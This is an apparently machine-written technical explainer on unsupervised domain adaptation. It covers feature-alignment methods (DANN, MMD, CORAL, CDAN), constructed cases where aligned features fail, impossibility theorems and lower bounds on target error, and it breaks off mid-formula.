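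For their smaller networks, Ganin and colleagues chose α by reverse validation. The adapted network labels the target examples, and the same algorithm then trains a second classifier with those examples as the source and the original source as the target. The developer measures this classifier's error on held-out source labels. In the stain example this would favour α = 1, because the colour rule calls every patch at B a tumour, and a classifier trained on those labels would misclassify about half the patches at A. But the error can also be low when the predicted target labels are consistently wrong. If B's true labels were the opposite of A's, a classifier trained on the predicted labels would still do well at A.

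Ganin and Lempitsky show that the best domain head gives an upper bound on the HΔH-divergence in the classical bound if it can represent every pattern of disagreement between two label heads. One way to ensure this is to build the domain head from two copies of the label head, followed by a small network that computes whether their outputs differ. In their experiments, they instead used ordinary fully connected layers, a choice they described as somewhat arbitrary.

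The longer paper by Ganin and colleagues requires only that the domain head can represent every possible label head. It relies on the 2006 bound with the H-divergence, and the earlier example of swapped colours contradicts that bound. Either way, the argument applies to the best possible domain head, while training produces one that has been updated for a limited number of gradient steps as the features change.

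### The first digit experiments

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on pairs of image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits on a plain background, and MNIST-M blends those digits into patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. Two other pairs used synthetic images as the source, with SVHN or real German traffic signs (GTSRB) as the target. The table compares DANN with a network trained only on the source and one trained on target labels.

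| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Trained on target | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

These gains were large for a method that used no target labels, but on three of the four pairs the adapted network still scored at least ten points below the one trained on the target. The first paper had reported 81.5% for MNIST to MNIST-M and 71.1% for SVHN to MNIST, so a difference of a few points between methods from this period is weak evidence that one is better.

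DANN failed in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN. The source-only network classified about 25% of the house numbers correctly, and adaptation did not improve on that. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from the features each network has before adaptation. SVHN is the more varied dataset, and the two domains' features already overlap to a large extent in a network trained on it, but are far apart in a network trained on MNIST.

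The gains were also much smaller on text. Ganin and colleagues compared DANN with an ordinary network of the same design on 12 pairs of Amazon product categories. DANN was more accurate on nine pairs, but its average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76.3% compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

Ganin and colleagues then repeated the comparison on features from a denoising autoencoder, a model trained on unlabelled reviews from both domains to reconstruct each review from a corrupted version. The ordinary network's average accuracy rose to 80.3%, even though these features had a larger proxy distance than the raw data. The bound allows target error to fall while the divergence rises, so this result does not contradict the theory, though Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to. It does show that the proxy distance can be a poor guide to which features transfer. Adding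 DANN to the autoencoder features lowered their proxy distance and raised average accuracy to 81.3%.

### Distances without a domain head

A developer can also compute d directly from the features, without training a second network. The simplest choice is the distance between the average source feature vector and the average target feature vector, but this misses any difference that leaves the averages equal.

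Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also compares averages, but only after a kernel has implicitly mapped each feature vector into a much larger space. A kernel k(a, b) is a measure of similarity between two vectors. The squared MMD is

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)],

where s and s′ are independent draws from the source features, and t and t′ from the target features. It is the average similarity within each domain, added up, minus twice the average similarity between domains. For a suitable ("characteristic") kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

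Suppose a single feature has source values −1 and 1, and target values 0 and 0, so both averages are zero. With the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), a source value has similarity 1 to itself and 0.135 to the other source value, so the average similarity within the source is 0.568. The average within the target is 1, and every source–target pair has a similarity of 0.607. The squared MMD is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.35, so it detects a difference between the domains even though their averages are equal.

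The squared MMD depends heavily on the width of the kernel. If the Gaussian is ten times wider, all the values look alike and the squared MMD falls to 0.00007. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) therefore combine several kernels in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*. Their deep adaptation network (DAN) starts from an eight-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They freeze the first three layers, whose features tend to be general, and penalise the MMD in each of the last three, whose features are more specific to the original data. They also replace the comparison of all pairs with an estimate whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

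CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances, meaning how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, use the loss

‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²,

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, d is now the number of features, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. They present it as easier to optimise than DANN or the MMD network. The formula does not compare the means, so shifting every target feature by the same amount leaves it unchanged. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges a further limitation, that the method may not preserve structure beyond second-order statistics. For example, a feature that is always −1 or 1, equally often, has the same mean and variance as one that is 0 half the time and ±1.41 otherwise.

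Sun and Saenko rely on the source loss to stop the network from mapping every image to a single point, which would make the CORAL loss zero. On the Office photographs, Deep CORAL's average accuracy over six pairs of domains was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% without adaptation. When they trained on source labels alone, the domains' features moved apart, and the CORAL distance grew to more than 100 times its value under Deep CORAL.

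The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The table compares it with the other measures for source values of −1 and 1.

| Target values | Difference in means | CORAL loss | MMD² | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4, 6 | 5 | 0 | 1.13 | 5 |
| 9, 11 | 10 | 0 | 1.14 | 10 |

The gap between the domains doubles from the second-to-last row to the last, but the MMD hardly changes because nearly all the source–target similarities are already zero. A domain head would separate the domains perfectly in both rows, so its accuracy wouldn't change either. The Wasserstein distance doubles, so its gradient can still guide the feature extractor when the domains are far apart.

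The earth mover's distance takes more computation for feature vectors. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, describe DeepJDOT, which approximates it on small batches. The method finds a soft matching between source and target examples, then trains the network to reduce a loss over the matched pairs. This loss includes the squared distance between their features and a penalty when the label predicted for the target example disagrees with the true label of the source example.

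### Aligning features together with predicted labels

The penalty in DeepJDOT addresses a weakness of the other methods. A domain head that receives only features cannot distinguish between training that has matched B's tumour patches with A's tumour patches and training that has matched them with A's healthy ones. Conditional methods add class information, but because the target has no labels, they have to use the network's own predictions.

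In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) do this with a conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), whose domain head receives every feature multiplied by every class probability. Suppose a patch has features (2, 1) and the label head gives it a 90% probability of tumour. The domain head then receives (1.8, 0.9) in the positions for tumour and (0.2, 0.1) in the positions for healthy tissue. It can therefore compare predicted tumours across hospitals, and do the same for predicted healthy patches. Appending the probabilities to the features instead worked less well in their experiments. When the product would have more than 4,096 entries, they approximate it with random projections.

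Using predictions creates a new problem, because training can reinforce wrong ones. In the stain example, a network that starts with the colour rule labels every patch at B as tumour. CDAN then places B's 500 healthy patches in the tumour positions, next to A's dark, mostly tumour patches, and trains the extractor to give the two groups similar features.

To limit the damage, a variant called CDAN+E gives uncertain predictions less weight in the domain loss. The weight is 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the weight ranges from 1.5 to 2, so even a 50% prediction counts three-quarters as much as a certain one. Confident mistakes get the full weight of 2. The weighting helps when correct predictions have lower entropy than incorrect ones, which Long and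 colleagues found was usually the case in their experiments.

The comparison of the methods used ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. The Office-31 dataset has 31 classes and three domains, while Office-Home has 65 classes and four domains, including clip art and photographs.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| DAN (MMD) | 80.4% | 56.3% |
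| DANN | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| CDAN | 86.6% | 63.8% |
| CDAN+E | 87.7% | 65.8% |

The gains vary widely between the pairs of domains in these averages. When transferring from Amazon product pictures to webcam images, accuracy was 68.4% without adaptation, 82.0% with DANN and 94.1% with CDAN+E. From webcam images to digital SLR photographs, it was already 99.3% without adaptation, and 99.1% with DANN. Long and colleagues attribute the larger gains on Office-Home partly to its many classes, since alignment that ignores classes has more ways to match the wrong ones.

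CDAN still requires assumptions about the target labels. Long and colleagues' bound for it contains λ*, because CDAN aligns the joint distribution of features and predictions, not of features and true labels. Using predictions also makes the alignment sensitive to differences in class proportions between the domains, and some later methods reweight the source classes to account for these differences.

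### Alignment in 2026

Researchers still use these methods, often where labelled data are easy to simulate but hard to collect. Lalor and colleagues trained a network on simulated gamma-ray spectra to identify radioactive isotopes, then adapted it with unlabelled spectra from a real detector. Reducing the MMD between the simulated and real features raised test accuracy from 75.4% to 90.4%. Of the seven adaptation methods they compared, MMD and domain-adversarial training gave the most consistent improvements. They caution that alignment without labels typically requires each isotope to produce similar spectra in both domains, and that differences in background radiation or detector response can prevent this. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses CDAN with the entropy weighting.

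*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines alignment with contrastive learning on unlabelled images from both domains. A contrastive loss trains a feature extractor to give two altered versions of the same image similar features and different images different features, while a domain head pushes the features of the two domains together. The method then freezes the extractor and trains a classifier on source labels. With networks trained from scratch, it had the highest accuracy among the ResNet-based methods on four of the six Office-31 domain pairs.

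Jiao and colleagues also prove a bound on the classifier's excess error, which is its loss minus that of an ideal predictor. Given enough unlabelled images, the bound shrinks as labelled source images are added, at a rate that depends on the number of features rather than the number of pixels. To extend this result to the target domain, they assume that P(Z) and P(Y | Z) are both the same in the two domains, but the domain head only encourages P(Z) to match.

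## Constructed cases where aligned features fail

Under the classical bound, λ* can rise while a network aligns its features. In a few small examples, it does so even though the source error and the divergence both look fine.

The crudest way to make features invariant is to send every input to the same point. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) starts with this constant map. It makes every distance between the two feature distributions zero, but it also forces h to give every input the same prediction.

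Requiring a low source error rules out the constant map when the classes are balanced, because its source error is then 50%. The requirement is less effective when one class is rare. If 10% of the source patches and half the target patches are tumour, a constant map that predicts "healthy" has a source error of only 10% but a target error of 50%. A developer who compares the source error with the share of tumours in the source data will still notice that the classifier has learned nothing. The harder cases combine perfect alignment with a source error of zero.

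### Two ways to align an interval

Zhao and colleagues construct a case on the number line where aligned features fail. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2.

| Domain | Inputs with label 0 | Inputs with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |
| Target | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 1.5 |

The rule that labels points between −0.5 and 1.5 as 1 and all others as 0 makes no mistakes in either domain, so covariate shift holds and, if H contains all such interval rules, λ* is 0.

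Now let g add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so the MMD, the CORAL loss and the Wasserstein distance are all zero, and no domain head can beat chance. But label 1 is in the upper half of the interval for the source and the lower half for the target. For example, the source input −0.3 and the target input 1.7 both become 0.7, although their labels are 1 and 0.

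Whatever h predicts for a feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Since both domains spread their features evenly over the same interval,

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1 for every h.

The rule "label 1 above 0.5" has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. Moving the cut-off to 0.6 raises the source error to 0.1 and lowers the target error to 0.9. The best joint error λ* has risen from 0 to 1.

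This example is consistent with the classical bound. On the raw inputs, half the HΔH-divergence is 1, because some pairs of interval rules disagree on the whole source and nowhere on the target. After the map, half the divergence is 0 and λ* is 1. For a classifier with no source errors, the bound is therefore 1 both before and after the map, but the map has moved the whole amount from the divergence term, which the developer can estimate, to λ*, which the developer can't.

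Source-only training on the raw inputs would have done better. Any interval rule that fits the source perfectly starts at −0.5 and ends at 0 or later, so it misclassifies at most half of the target. Label shift is not to blame either, since both domains have equal numbers of each label. (Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for domains with different class proportions is zero here.)

Suppose instead that g sends each target input x to 2 − x and still adds 1 to each source input. This flips the target interval as well as moving it. The target input 1.3 and the source input −0.3 now both map to 0.7, and both have label 1.

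| Map for target inputs | Features in both domains | ε_S | ε_T | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, x − 1 | Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip, 2 − x | Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer cannot use source labels and unlabelled target inputs to choose between the shift and the flip. Both give the same source features, source loss and distribution of target features, so more data of the same kind would not help.

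The safeguards described earlier don't help. CDAN compares features together with predicted labels, but these also match perfectly under the shift, because h makes the same prediction for a feature value of 0.7 in both domains. Entropy weighting has no effect if the wrong predictions are as confident as the right ones. Reverse validation gives the shift a perfect score if the reverse run learns the same map.

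Knowledge about the labels would help. Someone who knew that label 1 occupies a single interval could reject the shift, which places label 1 in two separate intervals, from −0.5 to 0 and from 1.5 to 2. Without that knowledge, the target labels could just as well be the opposite of those in the table, in which case the shift would be right everywhere and the flip wrong everywhere.

### Keeping one of two coordinates

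The shift and the flip can treat the two domains differently because the domains' inputs do not overlap. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which g treats every input the same way, keeping one coordinate and dropping the other.

The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. In both domains the label is 1 when x₂ is positive. Source points are spread evenly over two opposite quadrants and target points over the other two.

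| Quadrant | Domain | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Source | Negative | Positive | 1 |
| Lower right | Source | Positive | Negative | 0 |
| Upper right | Target | Positive | Positive | 1 |
| Lower left | Target | Negative | Negative | 0 |

Each coordinate on its own is uniform between −1 and 1 in both domains, so keeping either one gives perfectly invariant features. Each also fits the source perfectly, with the rule "label 1 when x₂ is positive" or "label 1 when x₁ is negative". On the target, the x₂ rule makes no mistakes and the x₁ rule is wrong on every point. The best joint error is 0 for x₂ and 1 for x₁. (The printed example has the sign of the x₁ rule reversed and assigns the failure to the wrong coordinate.)

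If x₁ is stain colour and x₂ is cell shape, this is the earlier example of two hospitals with swapped colours. In that example, the HΔH-divergence still detected the change because H contained both colour rules and shape rules. Once g has dropped shape, no shape rules remain to disagree with the colour rules, so the HΔH-divergence is zero too.

Johansson and colleagues use the example to test the strong assumption that some available representation is invariant and supports a perfect classifier in both domains. They argue that without this assumption, alignment cannot reliably find the best classifier, even with unlimited data. The assumption holds here because x₂ is such a representation, but the developer cannot identify it by alignment or any other method, because the same data would arise if the label depended on x₁ in both domains.

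The two terms of the bound move in opposite directions because fixing any g leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. This can't lower λ*, as noted earlier, and it can't raise the HΔH-divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of classifiers.

### Losing covariate shift in the features

In both examples, P(Y | X) is the same in the two domains, but P(Y | Z) is not. Johansson and colleagues trace the change to inputs that g merges, meaning different inputs that it sends to the same feature value. For discrete inputs,

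P_T(Y | z) = Σ P(Y | x) P_T(x) / Σ P_T(x),

where both sums run over the inputs x with g(x) = z. The source version has P_S(x) in place of P_T(x). Each domain therefore averages the same label probabilities, but with its own weights.

In the covariate-shift table from the hospital example, seven in eight irregular patches and one in four regular patches are tumour at both hospitals. If g merges the two kinds of patch, the probability of tumour is 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.50 at hospital A. At hospital B, where irregular patches are rarer, it is 0.16 × 0.875 + 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.35. The relation between features and labels therefore differs between the hospitals, even though the relation between inputs and labels is the same.

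Merging inputs is harmless if they all have the same label probabilities or occur in the same relative proportions in both domains. Keeping only x₂ in the square meets the first condition. Keeping only x₁ meets neither, because at each value of x₁ it merges a source point with a target point that has the opposite label.

An invertible g merges no inputs, so it always preserves covariate shift, but it also leaves the total variation between the domains unchanged. If P(X) differs between the domains, making P(Z) identical requires merging some inputs, and whether that does harm depends on labels the developer doesn't have. Sometimes merging helps, as in the stain table, where P(Y | X) differed between the hospitals and merging dark patches with pale ones made P(Y | Z) equal.

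### The impossibility theorems

A different algorithm might seem able to avoid these traps. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved limits that apply to every algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, whether or not it aligns features. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ*. The classical bound already shows that a small divergence and a small λ* are enough together. The theorems show that covariate shift can't take the place of either one:

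- Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough.
- Covariate shift and a small λ* are not enough.

More precisely, for any positive tolerance, there are a source domain and a distribution of target inputs such that, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives the algorithm a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half. This labelling satisfies covariate shift and keeps the divergence (or λ*, in the other theorem) within the tolerance. The theorem about small divergence covers every class H with a finite VC dimension on an infinite input space. The theorem about small λ* requires H to behave like a set of cut-offs on some part of the input space, as linear classifiers do.

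The proof for small divergence uses interleaved points, such as 12 points on a line numbered 0 to 11. The odd points are the source and all have label 0, while the even points are the target. H contains the rules "label 1 below t", for every cut-off t. Two such rules disagree on a stretch of the line, and in any stretch the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one. Each domain has six points, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1/6. With 1,000 points in each domain it would be 0.001.

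The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in either case, because no point belongs to both domains. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. Each prediction on a target point is wrong in exactly one case, so the classifier's two target errors add up to 1 and at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

If the target labels are all 1, λ* is 5/6. The rule "always 0" fits the source perfectly and is wrong on the whole target. The classical bound on its target error is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which is exact here, so no general improvement to the bound could remove the λ* term.

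For small λ*, the target lies at one end of the source. Source points cover 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 everywhere else. Target points lie between 0.95 and 1, where they alternate with source points as before. The target labels could again be all 0 or all 1. Half the divergence is about 0.95, but in either case some cut-off has low error in both domains.

Source-only training produces a cut-off of 0.85, which misclassifies 5% of the source and predicts label 0 for the whole target. Reweighting the source to resemble the target gives weight only to source points above 0.95. These all have label 1, so the resulting classifier predicts label 1 for the whole target.

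| True target labels | λ* | Target error, source-only | Target error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| All 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The training data are identical in both rows, yet reweighting turns complete failure into complete success in one and does the reverse in the other. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that one cannot trust reweighting merely because it makes the source inputs look like the target inputs.

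### Sample sizes when the domains overlap

Interleaved points satisfy covariate shift only because no input appears in both domains. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) show that a severe problem remains with finite samples even under the natural remedy of requiring the domains' supports to overlap.

The assumptions look very favourable. Covariate shift holds, and every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. The hypothesis class H contains only the rules "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect on the target. The HΔH-divergence is zero because the two rules disagree on every input. Redko and colleagues note that a single labelled target example would show which rule is correct.

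Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, and let s and t be the numbers of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. Suppose we want a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below one half. No algorithm can guarantee this if

s + t < √[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|].

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. The source is uniform over all inputs, and a randomly chosen half of them have label 1 while the rest have label 0. The target is uniform over one of these halves, but the algorithm doesn't know which. It learns almost nothing about which half it is until the same input appears in both the labeled source sample and the target sample. With s source examples and t target examples, the expected number of such matches is st/|X|, so the two samples need about √|X| examples each, by the same calculation as in the birthday problem.

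Even black-and-white 8 × 8-pixel images have 2⁶⁴ possible values. For these, the formula requires about 3.3 billion examples to achieve a target error of at most 10% with probability 90%. Ben-David (2012) concludes in the talk slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that these assumptions cannot guarantee meaningful learning from samples whose size is independent of the number of possible inputs.

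Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which samples only slightly larger than this minimum are enough. In these settings, most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source examples needed depends on the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning.

The difficulty remains even when labels are smooth rather than random, which is more realistic because similar images usually have the same label. Redko and colleagues give a version of the theorem for inputs with d coordinates between 0 and 1, where inputs with different labels must be at least 1/L apart. In this version, (L + 1)ᵈ replaces |X|, the number of possible inputs, in the formula. With L = 3 and the same accuracy as before, the minimum is about 812,000 examples for 20 coordinates and about 850 billion for 40. Ben-David also calls it unrealistically optimistic to assume that natural tasks have such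 a gap between classes everywhere.

### Whether real networks avoid bad pairings

A common reply is that these constructions allow pairings that would not occur in practice. A real network cannot compute every map equally easily, and real labels do not alternate from one point to the next. On this view, training usually finds the flip rather than the shift because of the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions more easily than others.

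Experiments support part of this reply. In *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021) conclude that invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for low target error. They attribute the success of alignment largely to pretraining and feature extractor design.

*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) compares two feature extractors when using DANN to adapt from MNIST digits to the coloured MNIST-M versions. With a convolutional extractor, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, the target features aligned well with the source features. With a fully connected extractor, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, the two domains still overlapped, but many target digits were placed among source digits of a different class. The target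 error was much higher with the fully connected extractor, and adding layers raised it above the error without adaptation.

So bad pairings do occur in trained networks, and the architecture can prevent them. It did so here because its bias suited the shift. MNIST-M changes a digit's colours and background but keeps its strokes, which small filters can detect in both domains. The reply therefore holds only if the functions a network learns most easily also match the labels correctly across domains.

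That assumption can fail even when the bias is sensible. In the interval example, a network can compute either map with a continuous function that bends twice. The flip rises to 1, stays level across the gap between the domains and then falls. The shift rises to 1, falls back to 0 across the gap and rises again, so its bends are twice as sharp. A preference for smoother functions would therefore select the flip, which is correct for the labels in the table but would be wrong if the target labels were reversed. In the square, keeping x₁ is as simple as keeping x₂, so a preference for simplicity favours neither. With real slides, it might favour stain colour over cell shape.

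Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analyses overemphasize hard but rare problems. They formalize this objection with a model that draws the source distribution, the target distribution and a shared labelling rule from a prior, and scores an algorithm by its average target error over those draws. The best algorithm predicts whichever label is most probable given the prior and the data. They measure a problem's difficulty by how uncertain the target labels remain after the algorithm has seen both samples.

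Suppose the prior assigns 90% probability to the target labels in the interval example and 10% to the opposite labels. Both possibilities produce the same data, so these probabilities stay the same however many examples arrive. The best classifier uses the flip and has an expected error of 10%. If the two probabilities were equal, no classifier could have an expected error below 50%.

The model assumes that the learner knows the prior. In practice, someone has to supply the 90% from their knowledge of how the two domains arose. If that person is mistaken and the opposite labels occur 90% of the time, the same classifier has an expected error of 90%.

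## A lower bound when class proportions differ

In the constructed cases, aligned features succeeded or failed depending on which target inputs they matched with which source inputs. If the two domains have different class proportions, every matching causes errors, and a short counting argument gives the minimum error.

Suppose 50% of the patches at hospital A are tumour, compared with 90% at hospital B. The classifier h uses only Z, so if P(Z) is the same at both hospitals, h labels the same share q of patches as tumour at each. The error at A is at least |q − 0.5|, because a gap between the predicted and true shares of tumour can only come from mislabelled patches. Likewise, the error at B is at least |q − 0.9|.

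| Share labelled tumour, q | Lowest possible ε_S | Lowest possible ε_T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Values of q outside this range make the sum larger, so for any classifier on invariant features

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |P_S(Y = 1) − P_T(Y = 1)|.

The classifier in the first row of the table makes no source errors, but its target error is at least 0.4. With 1,000 patches from each hospital, perfect alignment gives 500 of B's patches the same feature values as A's 500 healthy patches. B has only 100 healthy patches, so at least 400 of those 500 are tumours, and h classifies them as healthy.

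Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound for demographic groups instead of hospitals. In that setting, equal rates of positive predictions are a fairness criterion called demographic parity. They add that the worse-off group's error must be at least half the gap, which is 0.2 here.

Real alignment is never perfect, and their version for that case subtracts the total variation between the feature distributions:

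ε_S + ε_T ≥ TV(labels) − TV(features).

If the features differ by 0.1, the errors still add up to at least 0.3. Instead of the feature difference, one can subtract the difference in how often h predicts tumour at the two hospitals, which a developer can calculate without labels. The tumour share at B has to come from another source, such as the hospital's past diagnoses.

The inequality also implies that both errors can be zero only if the total variation between the two hospitals' feature distributions is at least 0.4. The best possible classifier could then identify a patch's hospital from its features at least 70% of the time. DANN trains its features to lower that accuracy to 50%.

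### The Jensen–Shannon version

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for domain adaptation in the paper that contains the interval example. It measures differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2,

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(P/M) over draws from P. With base-2 logarithms, D_JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. It is the number of bits that one draw reveals about its origin, if a fair coin decided whether to draw from P or from Q. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS is its square root, which, unlike the divergence itself, obeys the triangle inequality.

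For tumour shares of 50% and 90%, the tumour share in M is 70%. The two Kullback–Leibler terms are 0.126 and 0.168 bits. The divergence is their average, 0.147 bits, and the distance is the square root of the divergence, 0.383.

Write Ŷ for the predicted label, d_Y for the distance between the two domains' true label distributions and d_Z for the distance between their feature distributions. The proof has four steps:

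1. The prediction depends only on Z, so it can't reveal more about a patch's hospital than Z does. This is the data-processing inequality. The distance between the two hospitals' predictions is therefore at most d_Z.
2. By the triangle inequality, d_Y is at most the distance from true to predicted labels at A, plus the distance between predictions at A and B, plus the distance from predicted to true labels at B.
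3. Within one domain, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most √ε. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation, which for two classes is the difference between the true and predicted tumour shares. That difference can't exceed the error rate.
4. Together these give d_Y ≤ d_Z + √ε_S + √ε_T. The sum of the two roots is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), and rearranging and squaring gives the theorem.

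In its final form, which requires d_Y to be at least d_Z, the bound is

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

With invariant features, d_Z is zero and the bound is 0.383²/2, or about 0.07, whereas the counting argument gave 0.4 for the same hospitals. Most of the difference comes from the third step, which replaces a total variation of 0.4 with a divergence of 0.147. The last step halves that divergence. If the source error is known to be zero, the last step is unnecessary and ε_T is at least 0.147.

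The table compares the two bounds when the features are imperfectly aligned. Here Z is a single yes-or-no feature that 50% of A's patches have.

| Share of B's patches with the feature | Counting bound | Jensen–Shannon bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.073 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.044 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

When alignment is exact, the counting bound is always at least twice as large as the Jensen–Shannon bound. Otherwise, the Jensen–Shannon bound can be larger. Suppose that 40% of the source patches and none of the target patches are tumour, and that the feature is present in 30% of source patches and 70% of target patches. The total variation between the domains is then 0.4 for both the labels and the feature, so the counting bound is zero, while the Jensen–Shannon bound is about 0.01.

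*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to any number of classes and to CDAN. When CDAN's alignment is exact, the predictions again have the same distribution in both domains. The counting argument also extends to several classes, and the minimum becomes the total variation distance between the two domains' class proportions.

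### Separate encoders

Some methods train separate feature extractors for the source and the target, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Zhao and colleagues show in a corollary that the bound still applies, because the proof depends only on a shared classifier and similar feature distributions, however the features were computed. If B's own extractor produces features distributed like A's, h still labels half of B's patches as tumour.

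The bound would not apply to a separate classifier for B, which could assign the tumour label to 90% of the same features. But the developer has no labels from B to train one. They could instead estimate B's class proportions and reweight the source classes to match before aligning, though this needs further assumptions.

### What the bounds leave open

Both bounds are zero when the class proportions match, even though the target error can still be total, as in the interval example.

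The bounds also limit the sum of the source and target errors, so they limit the target error only indirectly. In the last row of the first table, the target error can be zero if the source error is 0.4. A classifier with these errors exists, but training on source labels won't find it.

Alignment raises the minimum target error when class proportions differ, but it can still reduce the actual error, because a network may start well above that minimum. If source-only training gives a target error of 0.5 at hospital B, an aligned network with an error of 0.4 is an improvement. Zhao and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that aligning features and reducing source error "will only increase the target error" when class proportions differ a great deal, therefore doesn't follow.

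Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, bound the target error by itself. When the feature distributions are equal, their result is

ε_T ≥ average change in P(Y | Z) − ε_S,

and when they differ, it subtracts a further term for the distance between them. For the interval example, the average change is 1 and the source error is 0, so the target error must be 1. The counting bound is a special case, because P(Y | Z) has to change by at least 0.4 on average if the overall tumour share changes by 0.4.

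The earlier upper bound has the same terms with a plus sign, so the two bounds together place the target error within ε_S of the average change in P(Y | Z). With a source error of 2%, the target error would be within two percentage points of that change, but measuring the change requires target labels. The lower bound is less useful when the source error is high. In the conditional-shift table, the average change is 0.15 and the source error is 0.20, so the lower bound is −0.05, while the actual target error is 0.35.

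In one example from Mehra and colleagues, as with the square, the training objective has two equally good minima, one with low target error and the other with high target error.

*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) gives another lower bound on target error alone. It applies to features that keep only the information some reference variable can explain. For example, if that variable leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the target label, the error is at least 10%, because a 10% chance of being wrong corresponds to that much uncertainty. The bound assumes a pairing of source and target inputs that the data don't supply.

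### How much accuracy invariance costs

A developer may accept less than exact invariance in exchange for accuracy. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) maps the possible combinations of the two. It treats the domain as a random variable D (A in the paper's notation) and describes each representation Z by two amounts of mutual information. I(Y; Z) is the number of bits of information the features carry about the label Y, and I(D; Z) is the number they carry about the domain. The ideal representation would keep all the label information and no domain information.

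They assume that the input determines both the label and the domain, so any loss comes from the representation. The most label information that invariant features can keep is then

H(Y) − Δ · H(D),

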